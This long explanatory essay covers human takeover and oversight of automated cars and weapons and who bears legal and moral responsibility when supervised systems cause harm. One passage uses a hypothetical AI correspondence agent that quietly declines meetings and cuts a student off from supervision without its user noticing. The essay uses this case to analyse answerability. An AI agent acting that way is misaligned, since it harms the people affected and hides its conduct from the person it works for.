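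Evidence from real roads has recently become much better, at least for level 2. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. They reviewed 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed the vehicle ahead, so that planned turns and stops at traffic lights wouldn't distort the results. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

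The danger often kept growing after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five.

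Simple mechanics explain part of this. Time to collision begins to rise only when

how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead > closing speed² ÷ gap.

A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second will hit it in three seconds if neither changes speed. If the lorry holds its speed, the driver must brake at more than 10² ÷ 30, or 3.3 metres per second squared, to increase the time to collision. With a gap of 60 metres, half as much braking would do. Resting a foot lightly on the pedal may count as a takeover and yet leave the car on course to hit the lorry.

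The 78.5 percent doesn't mean that drivers made things worse, because the cars were already closing in, brakes take time to work, and the recordings can't show what the automation would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. But the result does undermine any safety assessment that ends when the driver first touches the controls.

The same recordings offer some evidence on whether level 2 drivers notice trouble unprompted. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after a takeover, then compared the model with how the automation had been driving just before. Drivers were more likely to step in when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the modelled human driver would have. An attentive supervisor would do roughly the same. But the comparison improved predictions of a takeover only slightly, and the recordings centre on takeovers that happened, so they can miss drivers who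 should have intervened but didn't. Volunteers who install recording equipment in their cars may also pay more attention than most drivers.

A car sometimes fails to detect a hazard. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases separately, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video showed the vehicle ahead, but the car's logged signals didn't register it, registered it late or gave conflicting positions for it. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. A car can't prompt its driver to respond to a vehicle it hasn't detected, so a level 2 driver can't rely on being prompted.

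### How much warning is enough?

Experimenters most often give a distracted driver seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that this is enough, including early work in which drivers given seven seconds still had little awareness of the situation. The studies they compare recommend from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers had different goals. One team wanted a warning that was both safe and efficient and settled on 10 seconds. Another asked elderly drivers how they felt, and the drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

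Liang and colleagues propose adding up two quantities:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer is the time the driver has left to steer, brake and settle down once she has started to act. In the studies where it can be calculated, the recommended warning left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total is a little under 9 seconds, so the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 are reasonable for an average driver in an average situation. But a slow driver who takes 8 seconds to make her first input has only 2 seconds to do everything else before the car begins to stop.

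Longer warnings help only up to a point. If a warning comes too early, the driver looks up, sees nothing wrong and may treat it as a false alarm. One experiment found a seven-second warning suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adjust the warning to the driver and the road. They acknowledge that this requires predicting each takeover time, and that how large the time buffer should be needs more testing.

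The range of the car's sensors sets a harder limit on warning time. A car travels 233 metres in seven seconds at 120 km/h, and more than half a kilometre in 15 seconds at 130 km/h. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but sensors would have to recognise a fallen ladder from that distance. The car can therefore guarantee a long warning only for predictable events such as exits.

### What a camera can tell about a driver

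At level 2, a camera pointed at the driver checks whether she is looking at the road. At level 3 she is allowed to look elsewhere, so the car has to check only whether she could respond. Regulation 157 counts her as available if at least two separate signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if she leaves her seat. These checks should catch a driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back, but they can't catch one who is awake and engrossed in a chess game.

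Where drivers look partly predicts how they will respond. In a simulator experiment with a visually demanding task, researchers sorted drivers into low, medium and high risk by their gaze. The high-risk drivers reacted late in an emergency and more often did the wrong thing, but were no slower to get their hands and feet into position. A camera could have distinguished the three groups, which a sensor in the steering wheel would have rated alike.

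The evidence is strongest for the less informative sensors. Liang and colleagues class steering and pedal sensors as widely validated predictors of takeover time. They say visual attention strongly predicts delayed responses, but they still class it as emerging because cameras work poorly in bad light or when something blocks the view of the face. Wearable devices that track heart rate and similar signals might one day indicate how busy a driver's mind is, but movement and electrical noise disrupt their readings.

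A camera also can't distinguish a driver who is watching the traffic from one who is facing the road but thinking about something else. It can't prevent inattention by itself, so the car has to respond by sounding an alert, prompting the driver earlier, slowing down or refusing to drive. Each of these responses annoys an attentive driver when the camera is wrong, which gives makers a commercial reason to let the system tolerate more apparent inattention before it responds.

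### Cars on sale and cars on the way

Carmakers have introduced level 3 systems slowly. Honda leased a small number of level 3 saloons in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its first level 3 system in Germany in 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. China has approved level 3 cars model by model and limited each to particular places and speeds. Its industry ministry approved the first two in December 2025, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

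Several large carmakers plan to sell level 3 cars but have not yet delivered any to customers. Volkswagen has a permit to test one in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors will introduce its "eyes-off" system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to large petrol models, with no date for the wider rollout.

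Others are working on more capable versions of level 2. In November, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviewed a system labelled "Level 2++", which lets the driver nudge the car through awkward spots without switching the system off. Toyota plans to sell cars with the same label from 2028. *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* (News On Japan) describes travel with almost no manual operation, and with hands off the wheel even on ordinary roads.

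The plus signs in "level 2++" aren't part of SAE's scale. A level 2++ car, however well it drives, still needs a driver who watches the road and steps in unprompted, and who normally remains responsible for the driving. If the car rarely makes a mistake, she has little to do but wait for one, a task that Mackworth's radar operators and Bainbridge's plant operators did badly. Nudging the car through junctions may keep her more involved than monitoring alone. For long motorway journeys, a level 3 car with reliable takeover requests could well be safer, even though it lets her look away.

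The UN has separate rules for the two kinds of car. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that UNECE treats as level 2 and requires that it not impair the driver's control over the vehicle. Regulation 157 still covers automated lane keeping. The *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would narrow Regulation 157 by excluding lane keeping systems that already have approval under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

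### Standby drivers and supervisors compared

People often use the standby driver as a model for anyone who supervises a machine, but the comparison works better for some drivers than for others. The table uses the ten seconds from Regulation 157 and, for remote staff, Waymo's ratio of cars to workers on duty.

| | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver | Remote robotaxi staff | On-the-loop supervisor |
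|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the problem? | The driver | Usually the car | Usually the car | Often the supervisor, sometimes with an alarm |
| How much warning? | Possibly none | Normally ten seconds before the car starts to stop | No fixed time; the car can wait | From none to days |
| What happens on silence? | The car carries on, rightly or wrongly | The car stops | The car waits or decides for itself | The action goes ahead |
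| How many systems per person? | One | One | About 43 | From one to many |
| Can the person do the task unaided? | Yes | Yes, once she knows the situation | Not from a desk; they advise | Sometimes |

The level 2 driver's role closely matches that of the sailor beside a Phalanx in automatic mode. Both watch a machine that is usually right, must notice for themselves when it is wrong, and let it proceed by doing nothing. Psychologists' findings on long watches and complacency apply to both. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) report in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that operators of ships that hold their position automatically described their work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Calvert and colleagues argue that drivers, too, may have the controls within reach and still be unable to exert the control that the maker and the law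 expect of them.

The analogy with a level 3 driver fails at its most important point, because the car stops if the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over, while the gun fires if the sailor doesn't press anything. A weapon that worked like a level 3 car would hold its fire and request a decision when it reached the limits of its competence, and would not fire if no decision came. That default suits a car, where stopping is usually tolerable, better than a ship under missile attack.

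A driver also has to take over from the machine and keep driving, perhaps for an hour, while many supervisors only need to stop it. Someone who halts a program that is deleting records doesn't have to delete the right ones by hand, so poor performance after a takeover matters much less for her than for a driver or for Bainbridge's plant operators.

Drivers have the advantage of being able to do the task unaided. Almost everyone who owns a level 3 car has a licence and some recent practice, whereas no sailor can shoot down a missile by eye. But this ability is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the machine is doing. Calvert and colleagues recall the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died. The pilots could fly the aircraft, but they didn't know it had a new automatic control system and couldn't intervene successfully when faulty sensors gave that system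 wrong data.

A driver also has only one car, sits inside it, feels it brake and will be hurt if it crashes. Remote staff and supervisors of a dozen drones have none of these advantages. If anything makes up for this, it is that the machine can wait for them.

American policy also treats cars and weapons differently. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that defence policy requires human judgement over the use of force, while the US Department of Transportation no longer assumes in its guidance that a vehicle needs a human in control. Many people hope to make the driver unnecessary, but fewer want that for the person who supervises a weapon. A weakness in human supervision that carmakers can treat as temporary may therefore be permanent for an armed force.

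These takeover times should be applied to other settings with care. The average of 2.72 seconds comes mostly from people who heard or saw a takeover request in an experiment where they had reason to expect one. For a supervisor without an alarm, it leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and perhaps much of the time needed to understand it.

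## Where is responsibility presumed to rest when a supervised system does harm?

People usually presume that the supervisor is responsible for the harm, because she could have stopped the system. This is fair if she had a real opportunity to stop it, but sometimes she had a way to override it and no realistic chance to use it. Military rules and civilian laws mostly place duties on a wider group, including the people who chose, supplied and deployed the system. Philosophers disagree about who is to blame, if anyone, when everyone involved did their job properly.

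### What "responsible" can mean

A supervisor can be responsible for a harm in one sense and not in another. She is causally responsible if what she did, or failed to do, affected the outcome. This sense doesn't require a mind, and Miller (2025) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that it covers volcanoes and robots as well as people. She is morally responsible if it is fair to blame her for the harm, which philosophers usually think requires some control over the outcome and some understanding of it. She is legally responsible, or liable, if a court can punish her or make her pay. Someone who did nothing wrong can sometimes be liable, as when an employer must pay for an employee's careless mistake.

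A supervisor has duties even when nothing goes wrong, just as a lifeguard must watch the pool when nobody is in difficulty. Baum and colleagues connect these duties to blame through the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what a person answers for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand. If a supervisor's job was to stop a program from deleting the wrong records, she doesn't have to answer for it if the program emails them to a stranger.

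In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) call an assigned duty "role responsibility" and warn that it can far exceed a person's causal contribution. This can happen when an organisation gives someone a task without the authority to carry it out, or when the person has the authority but the machine is so much better at the task that the person rarely changes the result.

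### The presumption, step by step

The presumption rests on a short argument:

1. The supervisor held an override.
2. So she could have stopped the system.
3. She had a duty to stop it if it went wrong.
4. A person who could have prevented a harm, and had a duty to, answers for it if she doesn't.
5. So the supervisor answers for the harm.

The last three steps are hard to dispute. Most people would blame a night guard who watched a burglary on his monitor and didn't call the police. The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. An override is a formal power, meaning only that it works if the supervisor uses it. To have a real opportunity, she also needs a sign of trouble, enough time, enough knowledge to recognise the error, and an employer who lets her act on it.

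The supervisor may also have been able to prevent only part of the harm. If a program deletes 50 customer records a second and an attentive supervisor needs 40 seconds to stop it, 2,000 records are lost whoever is on duty. If she took 100 seconds because she was on a private phone call, the program deleted 5,000 records, and it is fair to hold her accountable for the 3,000 she could have saved. An investigator who asks only whether she had a stop button will blame her for all 5,000.

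A person supervising a system needs information as well as time. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and used it, but they had little information beyond the computer's mistaken classification.

A defender of the presumption can reply that the opportunity may have come earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash when it happens, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. Likewise, being too tired to notice the alarm doesn't excuse a supervisor who stayed up all night before her shift.

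Responsibility can also trace to someone other than the supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a pilot whose aircraft swerves automatically to avoid collisions. He can override it, but the standing policy is to leave split-second emergencies to the automation. Before flying, he must check that the cockpit will let him do what he may need to do. If he skips the check and then can't prevent a collision, his responsibility traces to the skipped check. If he checked properly and the fault was hidden, responsibility traces to the people who designed, built or maintained the aircraft. Designers must also make such checks feasible.

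Presuming that the supervisor is responsible is a reasonable starting point, provided that evidence can overturn the presumption. But the employer or the manufacturer usually owns the records of when the alarm sounded and what the screen showed, so a supervisor who must prove that she had no time to intervene may depend on the parties who benefit most from blaming her. It would be fairer to ask whoever holds the records to show that she did have time.

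### Duties on commanders and employers

In the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires "appropriate care" from everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. They must also follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Under the department's AI principles, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. So an operator who can override the weapon is one of several people with a duty, along with the commander who sent it. The directive doesn't define "appropriate care" or explain how to divide the blame if each of them was a little careless.

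The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might help an operator who is blamed for harm more than that requirement would, because records of similar incidents could show that nobody in her position had ever stopped the weapon in time.

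It can be just as hard to hold a commander responsible for a harm. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm arrives to find that its target formation has scattered. The drones might then attack individual tanks in a way that breaks the laws of war, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for that.

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty during use on the deployer, which is usually the organisation using the system rather than the employee at the screen. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.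 A company that assigns oversight to an untrained temp breaches Article 26 even if no harm results. Regulators can fine the company, but Article 26 doesn't give victims a right to compensation, so they must rely on other law, mainly negligence and product liability.

### Negligence and defective products

A person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it. Someone is negligent if

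B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a warehouse robot has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs €2 million, and that a better alarm would prevent it. P × L is €20,000, so an employer who refuses to spend €5,000 a year on the alarm is negligent.

The formula works less well for the supervisor. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, considers a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. No amount of effort would let a doctor check such a finding, so B is effectively infinite and failing to check isn't negligent. But judges look at the case after the patient has come to harm, and may conclude that somebody must have been careless. Htin warns that a law requiring people to do something they can't reliably do sets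 them up to breach it.

Htin would keep negligence but shift duties to employers and developers. Employers would have to train supervisors on how the system fails and give them displays they can use. Courts would presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The argument is that a developer can build in warnings once, more cheaply than thousands of users can each compensate for missing ones. The presumption would also help victims, who can rarely show what went wrong inside a model. But a developer could avoid it by completing the paperwork for every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

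The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. As Htin explains, the directive also eases the burden of proof when a system's complexity makes it too hard for a victim to show how the AI caused the harm. The victim must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely before a court will presume it.

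Under another clause in the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. The maker of a defective robot that injures a visitor must pay in full even if the supervisor's inattention contributed. If the robot injures the supervisor herself, a court may reduce her compensation when her own carelessness contributed. The directive doesn't help the victim when the product was sound and the employer gave one person too many machines to watch.

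Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because the defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was at fault. A supervisor sued by a victim couldn't defend herself by saying that the AI acted by itself, but if she had only half a second to stop it, that may still be relevant to whether she was negligent.

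| Rule | Who has the duty or liability | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | How to divide blame among them | The 2023 text, with a revision due by 3 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | Who compensates victims | Original start date of 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 or August 2028 |
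| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Harm from a sound product with poor supervision | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whether that person was at fault | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Blaming someone for what a machine does is fair only if that person could control or at least predict it. The maker and the user of a learning machine may be unable to do either, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

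In 2007 Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can't be just unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

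Putting a human on the loop adds a supervisor to Sparrow's list of those who might be held responsible, but this doesn't solve the problem if she had no real opportunity to intervene, because she then has as good an excuse as the others.

Miller replies that there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility. If politicians and commanders know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and deploy it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust deaths that follow. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share that responsibility. Miller would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

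This answers Sparrow's argument in cases where the danger was obvious. Someone who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though he didn't choose which child or intend to hit anyone. But recklessness carries less blame than deliberate killing. Miller's argument also weakens as the weapon improves. If a commander tested it thoroughly, restricted it carefully and had excellent reasons to expect no error, knowing that something might always go wrong seems too little to justify much blame. The gap therefore remains only for rare, unforeseeable failures in systems that people used with care.

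### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by proposing two conditions that a system must meet to count as under meaningful human control.

The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment, and would behave differently if they changed. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with a similar flaw could pass its tests without responding to the difference between a soldier and a civilian.

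The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap here, even though everyone means well, because no single person meets both requirements.

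By these conditions, a supervisor with an override isn't enough for control if she doesn't understand the weapon. She may not be strictly necessary if a commander understands it and uses it only where it behaves as intended. Without her, that commander would have to weigh the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the chance that the enemy could hijack it and much else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do this just because a procedure requires it.

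Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that tracking is the wrong requirement. He imagines setting his office thermostat and forgetting about a visit from a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason for more heat, but it is still under Wood's control, and the failure is his. He argues that limits on a weapon's targets and operations can likewise keep it under human control, and keep people responsible for it, even if nobody can override it after launch.

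Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by letting the required responsiveness vary with the setting, so a thermostat may need very little. They also count a weapon as under control if it faithfully carries out a commander's unlawful plan, so control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Wood's comparison also has a weakness, because a commander can't list most of what might happen on a battlefield, as a thermostat's owner can for one office. Still, if Wood is right, responsibility could be clearer for a tightly restricted weapon with no supervisor than for a loosely restricted one with an overloaded supervisor.

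### When blame settles on the operator

The anthropologist M. C. Elish described how people can blame a human operator who had little control over what happened. This may be more common than a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame. Elish called the pattern a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish found this pattern in accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

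Htin describes how social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk can be blamed whether they override it or follow it. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates against a family.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a mismatch between blame and control, so it applies only once someone has shown that the operator had little control. Operators do sometimes make inexcusable mistakes, and a defence lawyer could misapply the term to any of them. It doesn't cover the supervisor who could have saved 3,000 records, at least for the loss of those records.

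Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies themselves can create the mismatch. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms and identified two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume they can, governments feel free to adopt flawed algorithms, while agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

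Green asks for proof that oversight works, not for its abolition, so he can accept the objection that imperfect oversight still catches some errors that nobody would catch without a supervisor. A stronger objection is that good evidence often comes only from using a system, so his rule could block useful tools along with harmful ones. A small trial could provide some of that evidence, but it would probably miss the rare failures that matter most. Article 26 of the AI Act partly satisfies Green's demand by requiring supervisors to be competent and have real authority, but it doesn't require the deployer to show that they catch mistakes.

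### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. His argument depends on separating blame from answerability, an obligation to explain and justify oneself to people entitled to ask. Answerability in his sense is strict, meaning a person can owe an explanation without being at fault.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who heads a research group and has an AI agent handle her correspondence. Over several weeks the agent declines a series of meetings and quietly cuts a student off from supervision. The student is entitled to an explanation even if the professor was not careless. She might justify what happened by showing that the refusals were correct, or excuse herself by admitting that her instructions had a gap she couldn't reasonably have noticed. She could also deny that the agent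 caused the harm, or show that preventing it wasn't part of her role. Otherwise she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what the agent did.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the professor may have had no opportunity to avoid the particular harm when the agent declined a meeting, but that she could have taken precautions earlier against that type of harm. The agent's provider may have had an earlier opportunity too. If so, both are fully answerable, because on Kiener's view one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

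Kiener's argument is convincing about explanations, but it may not satisfy someone worried about the responsibility gap. Matthias and Sparrow asked whom it would be fair to blame or punish, and even when five people owe an explanation for a harm, it can be that no one deserves punishment. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question and that someone must decide who should answer first.

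Strict answerability is a mild and useful demand on a supervisor with an override. She should tell investigators what she saw, when she saw it and why she did not intervene, because nobody else can. The practical risk is that employers rarely separate explanation from blame as clearly as philosophers do.

### Putting a number on a person's share

Douer and Meyer first consider an existing model for a single event with a known outcome. In that model, a person's responsibility is

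1 ÷ (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others did, that would have made her own choice decisive. If two supervisors each have a working stop button and neither presses it, either could have prevented the harm alone. N is 0 for both, and each scores 1. If stopping the machine requires both of them to turn a key and neither does, N is 1 and each scores one half.

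That model needs to know exactly what happened, so it is of little use to someone designing a system. Douer and Meyer's own measure, ResQu, estimates a person's average causal share over many future events. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a system in which a machine chooses and a person can override it, the measure is

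person's share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the final outcome and Y is the machine's choice. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's choice is known. If the machine's choice always determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is 0, while if the choice gives no information about the outcome, the person's share is 1.

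Suppose that a machine chooses to act half the time, and that a supervisor vetoes 5 percent of its actions at random.

- An action goes ahead in 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5 percent of cases, so H(Z) is about 0.998 bits.
- If the machine chooses not to act, nothing happens and no uncertainty remains. If it chooses to act, the 5 percent chance of a veto leaves 0.286 bits. The average of the two is 0.143 bits.
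- Her share is 0.143 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.14.

She earned that 0.14 share by vetoing at random, which helps nobody. If she vetoed half of the machine's actions by tossing a coin, her share would rise to about 0.62. A supervisor who vetoed 5 percent of the actions, and only the wrong ones, would also have a share of 0.14. The share measures how much influence a person has, not whether she uses it well. An employer who treated a high share as proof of meaningful oversight would reward erratic supervisors.

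Douer and Meyer mostly avoid this problem by assuming a rational person who combines the machine's classification with her own information. They apply the model to a weapon that must distinguish targets from harmless objects. A fifth of the objects are targets, and the person and the machine use the same weights for mistakes. The results depend mainly on how well the person and the machine can each identify the targets.

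| Ability to tell targets from other objects | Person's share |
|---|---|
| Machine more than three times as good | Close to 0 |
| Machine more than twice as good | Below 20 percent |
| Equal, and both good | 40 to 60 percent |
| Equal, and both poor | 60 to 80 percent |
| Person more than three times as good | Close to 100 percent |

The person in this model always makes the final decision, but her share of responsibility almost disappears when the machine is much better than she is, because she has good reason to follow it. Her share rises again if her values are very different from the designers'. With a machine three times as good as she is, it rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when her threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. For example, an operator who cares far more about civilians than the programmers did would overrule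 the machine more often.

The model gives the same share of responsibility to a person in the loop and a person on the loop, which Douer and Meyer take as a sign that the two roles differ less than people think. But this result depends on ignoring time limits. When time runs out, the action is blocked if the person is in the loop and goes ahead if the person is on the loop. If the supervisor in the worked case were too late for half of her vetoes, her share would fall from 0.14 to about 0.08.

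*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer, 2019) tested the model in an experiment that gave people classification systems of differing ability. The model was useful for predicting both how people behaved and how responsible they felt, once it allowed for some systematic biases. The results imply that people contribute little when the system is far better than they are, even if they formally have a major role.

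Douer and Meyer hope that such figures will protect people from blame for outcomes they barely influenced. But an average can also protect a supervisor who deserves blame. Someone whose share is 2 percent over a year may still have watched one obvious error unfold and had a minute to stop it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers three measures for harms that have already happened, but these also estimate an average person's contribution. A court would still need to find out what the particular supervisor knew and did.

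### How responsible supervisors feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the choices available to a supervisor affect her sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

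In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who didn't differ significantly from each other. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. The groups didn't differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer, but people with one action and people with six did differ in how responsible they held the AI system. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system.

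In the first nine flights, participants with one option made better decisions than everyone else, while cutting six options to four or two brought no significant improvement. The AI therefore made the drone safer only when it left the supervisor a single action to accept or reject. Participants rejected that action in only about 3 percent of decisions, and people in the other three groups rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was only a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing couldn't have resolved the situation. They warn that designers might offer such choices to make a supervisor feel responsible.

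In the study's tenth flight, no available action could have saved the drone, yet people with six options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. The participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, and professionals might judge the situation differently. But if the effect holds at work, a supervisor's guilt is poor evidence that she was to blame, and investigators should check which of her options would have prevented the harm.

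## Who answers for a crash when the car was driving?

The driver is usually responsible, at least in part. In most countries, someone who switches on a system that steers and brakes is still legally the driver and must watch the road. Since 2017, Germany has let drivers of more capable cars look away, as long as they take over when the car asks or when the need is obvious. Under a British law passed in 2024 but not yet fully in force, courts couldn't convict a driver over how the car drove itself until the time to respond to a takeover request had run out. These rules mostly concern the driver's guilt, and a manufacturer may still have to pay the victims. In 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash, although it found the driver mainly responsible.

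### Three ways to treat the driver

A driver using a level 2 system must watch the road at all times, so she remains responsible for the car while the system is driving. In 2022 California charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter over a December 2019 crash in the state. The car was on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, when it ran a red light and killed two people. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a motorist using such a system.

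Germany had to change its law before anyone could use a level 3 car as intended. Researchers at the Bundestag, the German parliament, wrote in 2018 that such driving had until recently been unlawful or at least doubtful, because the driver attends to other things. New sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, and the reinsurer Gen Re explains that the driver may now turn away from the traffic and the controls. The statute, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, still treats whoever activates the system and uses it to control the car as the driver, even while that person isn't steering.

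The permission comes with conditions for both the car and the driver. The car must let the driver override it at any time, recognise when a person needs to drive, and signal this with sufficient time to spare, though the Act doesn't set a number of seconds. The driver must stay alert enough to respond. She must resume control immediately when the car signals her to, or when she realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. According to a Bundestag paper, "immediately" means without culpable delay, which courts must judge case by case.

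Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits in a position to control an authorised car but isn't controlling it. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, including its use of signals and lights. This immunity ends once the car has issued a proper takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, and the time allowed for responding has run out. Even then, she remains immune if the offence resulted from the car failing to do what its authorisation requires when a driver doesn't respond.

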